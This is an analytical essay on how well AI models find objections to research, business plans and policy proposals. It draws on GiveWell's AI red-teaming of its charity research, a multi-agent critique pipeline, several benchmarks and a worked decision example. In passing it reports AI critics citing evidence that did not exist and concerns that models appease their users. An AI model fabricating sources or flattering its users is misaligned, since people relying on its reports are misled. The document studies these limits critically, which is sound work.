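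Finding this mistake required comparing a number in the spreadsheet with another organisation's figure. The AI critics of 2025 would have struggled to do that, because they worked mainly from reports and a literature summary and could not handle the spreadsheets. The mistake also did not involve the logic of the programmes, so a critic could have read the reports carefully without noticing it.

Another of GiveWell's mistakes was large but did not change its grants. GiveWell had assumed that only about 5% of people would get bed nets from other sources if it did not pay for them. It now estimates that 23% to 29% of young children in four countries would use such nets, which lowers the cost-effectiveness of its campaigns there by 20% to 25%.

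The human team also missed problems. After the exercise, GiveWell received feedback that the main analysis behind its vitamin A estimates showed signs of substantial publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. A critic that searched the literature might have found this.

The two exercises differ too much to support the conclusion that people find the objections that affect funding and AI finds the rest. Five people worked for two weeks on each of four charities, which comes to about 1,600 hours, not counting the supporting researchers and outside experts. The six AI reports took 75 minutes each, or about seven and a half hours in total, and somewhat more with the extra runs on malaria drugs. Only bed nets and malaria drugs were covered in both exercises. Before the AI reviewed them, GiveWell had spent two years fixing the problems its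 staff had found, so the AI had fewer obvious mistakes left to find.

The tasks also differed. The human team looked for weaknesses in how GiveWell works, such as consulting too few outside experts, while the AI looked for gaps in one report at a time. Each of the 14 human findings is a theme that covers several objections, so comparing 14 with the AI's 17 makes little sense. GiveWell followed up the human findings for a year before estimating their effect on grants, and that estimate is its own judgement of what it would have done without them. GiveWell has made no such estimate for the AI's objections.

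The review of malaria drugs comes closest to a direct comparison of AI and staff objections. While the AI was reviewing the drugs, a separate GiveWell team was examining the programme's monitoring, implementation and costs. The AI raised some of the same concerns, including whether parents give their children the second and third day's doses at home and whether estimates of the number of eligible children are accurate. None of its useful objections was new to GiveWell. This suggests that, with 75 minutes of staff time, the AI can find some of the concerns that a team takes several weeks to find, but GiveWell does not report how many of the team's concerns the AI missed.

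A fairer test would give an AI critic and a new human team the same documents and number of staff hours, then have researchers judge their objections in a mixed list without knowing where each came from.

### Whether the method or the model was at fault

In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a developer with no inside access to GiveWell attributes its poor red-teaming results to the use of a single prompt, which requires one AI model to read everything, think of objections, find evidence and estimate effects at once. The developer instead built a pipeline of several AI agents, each a model with a narrow task.

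One agent divides the research into separate questions. Other agents investigate one question each, using a short file that lists the data GiveWell uses, the adjustments it already makes and what not to re-examine. Another agent then looks for evidence for every factual claim, so the agents that think of objections don't supply the citations. A further agent runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much the estimate changes. Two more agents argue for and against each objection, and the last one writes the report. A run on water chlorination cost about $30.

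The pipeline produced 31 objections to the chlorination research, of which 30 passed the evidence check and 28 survived the argument. The developer reports this as a rate of about 90%, compared with GiveWell's 15% to 30%, and reports no invented citations.

GiveWell's rate is the share of objections that its own researchers thought worth pursuing, whereas the pipeline's rate is the share that other AI agents let through. The developer acknowledges that the filters may be too lenient. When the pipeline later reviewed bed nets, every objection passed the filters, although GiveWell's researchers had found very little there that they did not already know. Until those researchers judge the pipeline's objections, nobody can say what share is useful.

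One of the pipeline's four "critical" findings was that *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, resists chlorine. GiveWell's AI had raised the same problem, though without a verified citation, and GiveWell's researchers did not include it among the four objections they considered worth pursuing. They may have judged that their estimate already allows for it, since the trials measured the effect of chlorine among people exposed to many different germs. The pipeline's source materials also included GiveWell's published AI output, so its findings are not fully independent of the results it was meant to beat.

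Another forum reader pointed out that GiveWell had used GPT and the pipeline used Claude, so the model could explain the improvement. The developer answered that any decent model would have done as well, but did not test this. Running the same pipeline on GPT, or giving Claude GiveWell's single prompt, would have shown whether the improvement came from the model or the pipeline. GiveWell's impression that newer models doubled the share of useful objections suggests that the model matters.

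The pipeline's design is still sensible. In the tests with planted errors, a system that always opened the cited papers caught more false citations in astrophysics than models that relied on memory. The pipeline applies the same idea by checking evidence in a separate step. Running code on the spreadsheet also addresses the problem of baseless effect sizes. These changes probably make the objections easier to check, but they may not make them more important.

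GiveWell had decided that the gains from using several agents would probably not justify the trouble. Phillips replied to the developer that GiveWell had since built such a system and it performed better than the original procedure. Most of its agents play different kinds of critic, and others check the quality of the results. He gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the new system finds more novel objections or only produces fewer bad ones.

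*Pressure-Testing Our Research as GiveWell Grows* (GiveWell, 2026) summarises a podcast recorded on 21 August. GiveWell has trained an AI model that, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets that staff used to find by tedious checking, but GiveWell reports "more limited success" in using AI to find weaknesses in its research. This matches the tests with known errors, where AI critics did best on mistakes that can be checked against a clear standard.

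GiveWell decided not to renew a grant for chlorine dispensers in Uganda, Malawi and Kenya after outside surveys in Uganda and Malawi showed that fewer people were using the chlorine than its water team had thought. The 2023 exercise may have helped, because it listed the lack of independent checks on programmes among ten areas for more work, and GiveWell responded by spending $900,000 on outside surveys of water programmes. The developer's pipeline also listed declining use of chlorine as a critical problem, but this was a prediction, and GiveWell needed surveys to find out how many people were using the dispensers.

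## Objections to strategy and policy documents

Business plans, policy proposals, grant applications and GiveWell's reports are all written to show that a course of action will work. Researchers have tested models on all of these, but usually by having a model write, score or rank them, which is easier to measure than whether it can identify their flaws.

### Business plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared AI business plans with human ones. The study used ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, read each applicant's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan. A model also corrected the spelling and grammar of the originals, so that tidier writing would not give the AI plans an advantage. 250 people with investment experience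 each rated one version of every plan, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it.

Raters scored the AI versions of the applications 0.14 standard deviations higher than the originals and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend admitting them. The lead came from the rejected applications, where it was 0.29 standard deviations. AI versions of the accepted applications scored about the same as the originals. The raters were judging untested plans, and AI research ideas lost a similar lead once researchers carried them out.

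In a second test, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition using the judges' own rubric. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average score from the three to five investors who had judged each plan. Agreement was strongest on finances (coefficient of 0.57) and weakest on innovativeness (0.21), which fits the finding that AI reviewers of scientific papers are weak on novelty.

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim also asked GPT-4 to act as devil's advocate against a short plan for a business school that had received $1 billion and wanted to focus on technology and entrepreneurship. GPT-4 produced 15 objections, including that the curriculum could soon be out of date, that investing in students' start-ups raises ethical problems and that an unconventional school might struggle to get accreditation. They call these reasonable and think an expert might have raised them. But no expert scored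 the objections or wrote a competing list, and these three would apply to many business schools with similar ambitions, whatever their funding.

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, each comparing language models' rankings of 60 business models with experts' rankings. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'.

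The draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions with real outcomes rather than with expert opinion, which can be wrong. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons, and predicted which would raise more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had the highest correlation with the actual ranking, at 0.74. Correlations for the human forecasters, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining predictions from several models, or from models and people, did not beat the best model.

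This is good evidence that a model can pick the more successful of two plans better than experienced managers can. Crowdfunding is a favourable case, though, because the result depends on what appeals to thousands of strangers, and models have read a great deal of what strangers write. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the model knows what is wrong with the weaker plan. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does, reporting that in earlier benchmarks strong models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt to new conditions and respond to competitors. A critic with the same weakness might not think to object that a rival will cut its prices.

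### Policy proposals and grant applications

The tests on policy are further from the task of finding objections. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a model judge's scores for open-ended answers to policy questions correlated at 0.87 with scores from doctoral candidates in public policy. Both used a scoring rubric written in advance, and real proposals don't come with one. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on cases from published research in economics and social science and found that they systematically failed on the counter-intuitive ones. Objections would be most useful in these cases, because the people who wrote a policy have probably relied on the same intuition.

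*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) compares individual objections, but only two of its proposals came with expert reviews. It also notes that reviewers may list only the problems they need to reject a proposal, so an expert may have noticed problems that their review leaves out. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), scores from Gemma 3, an open Google model, correlated at only 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Even the best model agreed with individual reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other.

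### Conceptual arguments

Many strategies depend on claims that nobody can test before acting, so people can only argue about them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers arguments of this kind about ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects. It contains 951 critiques of short position texts, about half of them written by models, each rated from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality, which is close to depth, measures how much the point under attack matters to the position. Strength measures how successfully the critique attacks that point. A critique that scores highly on both comes close to refuting the position.

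One of the position texts claims to reach a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique objects that the moral claim is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored the first critique 0.9 and called it "devastating". The two critiques look similar, and a hurried reader might make the same mistake.

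Experts also disagreed at first. On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by a weighted average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. After four to six raters discussed a set of 52 critiques for seven or eight hours, only three large disagreements remained. Most of the initial disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. The raters were close colleagues who shared a detailed rubric, so strangers would probably agree less.

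In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) later combined an enlarged set of 1,461 critiques with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and in August 2026 the highest was 73.6 out of 100, for Claude Opus 5. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the human ratings contain some noise. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the critique part of the index is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

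The index measures how well models judge critiques. Cooper and colleagues have a method for scoring critiques that models write, but have not yet added it to the index. Some of the position texts concern the risks of advanced AI, so the index is the closest of these tests to AI governance. None of the tests has experts and models criticise the same AI governance plan, and there may be no published test that does.

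### When an objection changes the decision

Suppose a government is considering a plan to make companies report serious accidents with AI systems to a new regulator. The plan works only if parliament passes the law, companies comply, and the regulator uses the reports to prevent similar accidents. The government puts the probabilities of these steps at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each assuming the earlier steps succeed. The plan therefore has a probability of about 0.50 (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) of working, and the government will adopt any plan whose probability of working is above 0.40.

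One critic raises three objections, all correct. Parliament's timetable is crowded, the reporting form is confusing and the regulator's software is old. Each lowers the probability of a different premise by 0.02, so the plan's chance of success is 0.78 × 0.68 × 0.88, or 0.47, and the plan goes ahead. Another critic raises ten objections, and nine are wrong. The tenth is that an existing confidentiality law would stop the regulator from telling other companies what it learns. This cuts the probability of the last premise from 0.9 to 0.3 and the plan's chance of success to 0.17.

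If a study scored these critics by the share of their objections that were correct, the first would get 100% and the second 10%, although only the second would have stopped the government from making a mistake. Counting objections is therefore a poor way to judge whether a critic is useful. It would take nine minor objections of the same size, three against each premise, to bring the plan just below 0.40.

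For each premise, the government can calculate in advance how far the estimate would have to fall to change the decision, assuming the other two estimates are right.

| Premise | Estimated probability | Plan rejected if this falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the law | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Companies comply | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The regulator prevents similar accidents | 0.9 | 0.71 |

An objection can matter before anyone is sure that it is right. If the government thinks there is a one in three chance that the confidentiality law applies, it should lower the last premise to 0.7, which reduces the plan's chance of success to 0.39. Asking a lawyer would then be far more useful than correcting the reporting form, because the answer would change the estimate to either 0.50 or 0.17. Whether an objection is decisive also depends on the lowest chance of success the government would accept. If that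 were 15%, it would go ahead even if the lawyer confirmed the problem.

### How strategy differs from science

The accident-reporting plan might depend on the regulator being able to share what it learns, yet never mention confidentiality. Strategy documents leave many premises like this unstated, whereas scientific papers have to describe their data and methods. Tests with planted errors don't cover such premises, so the high detection rates on clinical trials probably overstate how well AI critics would do on strategy documents.

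Objections to scientific work can also be checked sooner than objections to strategy or policy. Faulty randomisation can be confirmed as soon as someone points it out, but it may take years to learn whether companies will comply with a law, and if the government drops the plan, nobody finds out. Until the outcome is known, people can only judge an objection by how plausible it sounds, which probably makes AI critics look better than they are, as it did with untested research ideas. Cooper and colleagues add that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer, because training depends on reliable feedback. Human strategists lack that feedback too. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite research by Philip Tetlock in which seasoned experts often predicted no better than chance, so AI critics may have weaker competition in strategy than in science.

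Some of the most important facts about a strategy are private. In scientific peer review, referees and models read the same manuscript, but the people who wrote a plan know what the minister told them, how much money is left and which options they have already rejected. Many objections from an AI critic without these facts will be about points that insiders have already settled, so the critic would compare less well with an insider than the evidence from peer review suggests. That evidence is a better guide to how the critic would compare with a consultant who has only the document.

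The fourth difference, which may favour AI critics, is that strategy has no agreed standard of severity, since one board will accept risks that another will not. Scientists often complained that AI reviewers ignored their field's standards. That failing matters less in strategy, so AI critics may be more useful there than the evidence from science suggests. But without a standard, readers also find it harder to dismiss an exaggerated objection, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

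### The case for relying on AI critics

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim note that a human devil's advocate takes days of skilled work, which discourages organisations from using one. An AI critic takes much less, so organisations could test every draft, and a single decisive objection would make up for many useless ones. AI critics repeat one another, but the panel calculation suggests that the first two or three are still worth having.

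Language models can also search literature that nobody on the team has read. GiveWell's AI did this for syphilis, but it also cited evidence that did not exist. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes, so the false ones are mainly a reason to check the model's sources.

AI critics have been most successful at finding inconsistencies, and a long strategy contains many claims to compare. For example, the budget for the new regulator might pay for 12 inspectors while the timetable assumes 40. Authors can often fix such mistakes without changing the plan, but if the regulator needs 40 inspectors and can only afford 12, the third premise is doubtful.

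Junior staff may not want to tell a chief executive that a plan is bad, but Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim argue that models don't have this inhibition. People playing devil's advocate can also struggle to argue for points they don't believe, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The paper describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate made groups examine information more carefully and improved their decisions under some conditions. However, it notes that this research has concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers.

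Models may defer in a different way. Developers train them to give answers that people like, and Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that this could make a model appease its user, and that safety training could make it slower to question accepted ideas. In their tests, newer models still judged critiques better than older ones, so any such effect did not outweigh the improvements. But those models were judging other people's arguments, so the tests are weak evidence of how a model responds to a plan its user is proud of.

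### The case against relying on them

Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem in strategy than in science. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between opposing strategies on seven questions, 50 times each. Nearly all the models favored distinctive products over low prices, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term results over short-term ones. The models differed substantially only on whether a company should explore new markets or make the most of existing ones.

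Romasanta and colleagues then tried to change ChatGPT-5's preferences in more than 15,000 trials with different prompt wordings and another 15,000 with different company descriptions. Rewording the prompt changed the share of biased answers on the first two questions by less than 2%. Describing the company changed the share by an average of 11% across all the questions.

These questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show that the models' preferences are mistaken. A model that chose each option half the time would not be a better strategist. But advice that barely depends on the company will sometimes be wrong. Low prices, for example, have worked very well for Walmart and Costco. If a retailer asked several models to critique its plan to launch a premium brand, they might all criticise the timetable and the marketing budget without questioning whether customers want a premium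 brand.

Romasanta and colleagues advise users to ask a model for the strongest case for the strategy that models tend to reject. This probably helps, because a model can usually argue for a position when told to, but the researchers did not report testing it. The user also has to know which assumption to attack.

AI critics also misjudge severity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o marked answers that models had written for a Polish legal exam. Its marks for style were close to those of the official examiners, but it marked the substance much more generously and overlooked many weaknesses in law and logic. GPT-4o is an old model, and the steady rise in scores for judging critiques suggests that current models do better. Human experts also disagree about severity until they discuss it.

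*This House Debates AI* (2026) tested a model against human experts in Oxford-style debates, where the model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and most other matters of substance. If the same is true of written objections, fluency may make a model's objections seem newer or stronger than they are. Someone who knows the subject can tell whether a point is old, but in a small organisation that person is often the author of the plan, who has a reason to dismiss objections as old.

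All of these faults add to the work of sifting AI objections, most of which were not useful even to GiveWell. But a reader who knows how much each premise would have to weaken to change the document's conclusion only has to investigate the objections that could weaken a premise that much.

### A practical procedure

These arguments suggest five steps for reviewing a plan. Nobody seems to have tested the steps together, and most of the evidence for the individual steps comes from tasks other than reviewing plans.

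| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List the premises and how far each would have to fall | Untested |
| Have experts write their objections before they see the AI's | Untested for objections, though AI help made people's stories and everyday ideas more alike |
| Use critics from different model families | Partly tested in science, where critics from three companies still repeated one another |
| Rank objections by their effect on the decision | Untested, and GiveWell found the AI's own estimates of impact unreliable |
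| Check the evidence, starting with the highest-ranked objections | Tested in science, where opening the cited papers caught more false citations in astrophysics but not in machine learning |

The list of premises should include dull ones, such as whether the regulator has the legal power to do what the plan requires. After the team has written its list, a model can suggest additions, since the team is least likely to notice what it has taken for granted.

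The experts write their objections separately and hand them in before anyone runs the AI critics, so that the models' objections don't influence what the experts overlook. This also gives the organisation a record of what the AI critics added, which would help it decide whether to use them again.

A panel of two or three models from different companies is probably enough, with one instructed to argue for the opposite strategy. The Kickstarter study found no benefit from combining models, but it combined their predictions. A panel of critics pools objections, so one model can contribute a point the others missed.

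Somebody other than the plan's author should rank the objections by supposing that each one is true and estimating how much it would lower confidence in a premise. A model could do a first sort, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that the weak AI-written critiques in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues include ones that model judges tend to overrate. After extra training, one model rejected more of these critiques, but that result alone does not show that the model was responding to their content.

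The checker then works down the list and stops when the remaining objections could not change the decision even if all were true. In the accident-reporting example, the three minor objections would leave the plan at 0.47, so the government could decide without investigating them. A false citation is not enough reason to drop an objection, as with GiveWell's concern about piped water.

### A study that would settle the matter

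A proper test would need around 100 unpublished strategy and policy documents from organisations willing to share the private background with the researchers. If experts alone found a decisive objection to 20% of the documents, and experts with AI critics found one for 40%, researchers would need about 80 documents in each group to detect the difference at the 5% significance level with 80% power. They would need somewhat fewer if every document went to both groups. A smaller difference would require many more documents.

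The study would compare four ways of criticising each document: experts alone, AI critics alone, the five-step procedure, and experts given as much extra time as the procedure's sifting takes. The last group would test whether any improvement came only from spending more time. Every critic would list its five most serious objections, because experts might otherwise stop after finding enough to reject the plan. A model would rewrite all the objections in one style, and a person would check that their meaning had not changed.

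Decision-makers would estimate each plan's chance of success before reading the objections, after reading them, and again after staff had checked them. The difference between the second and third estimates would show how often incorrect objections had persuaded them. This matters because the raters in *This House Debates AI* tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether model or human.

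Judging the objections would take the most time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists rated objections without discussing their ratings and spent less than ten minutes on each, on average. Cooper and colleagues needed about 30 to 50 person-hours to discuss 52 critiques. A panel could therefore discuss only the objections that a first rater thought might change the decision, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the rater had missed.

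The critics would also have to turn any objection about the future into a dated prediction with a probability. For example, a critic might give a 70% chance that fewer than half of companies will report their accidents in the first year. Researchers could score these predictions later, but only for plans that went ahead. A funder with more good plans than money could solve this by choosing at random among those close to its threshold, including some that drew serious objections, and then checking whether those did worse than the others it funded.
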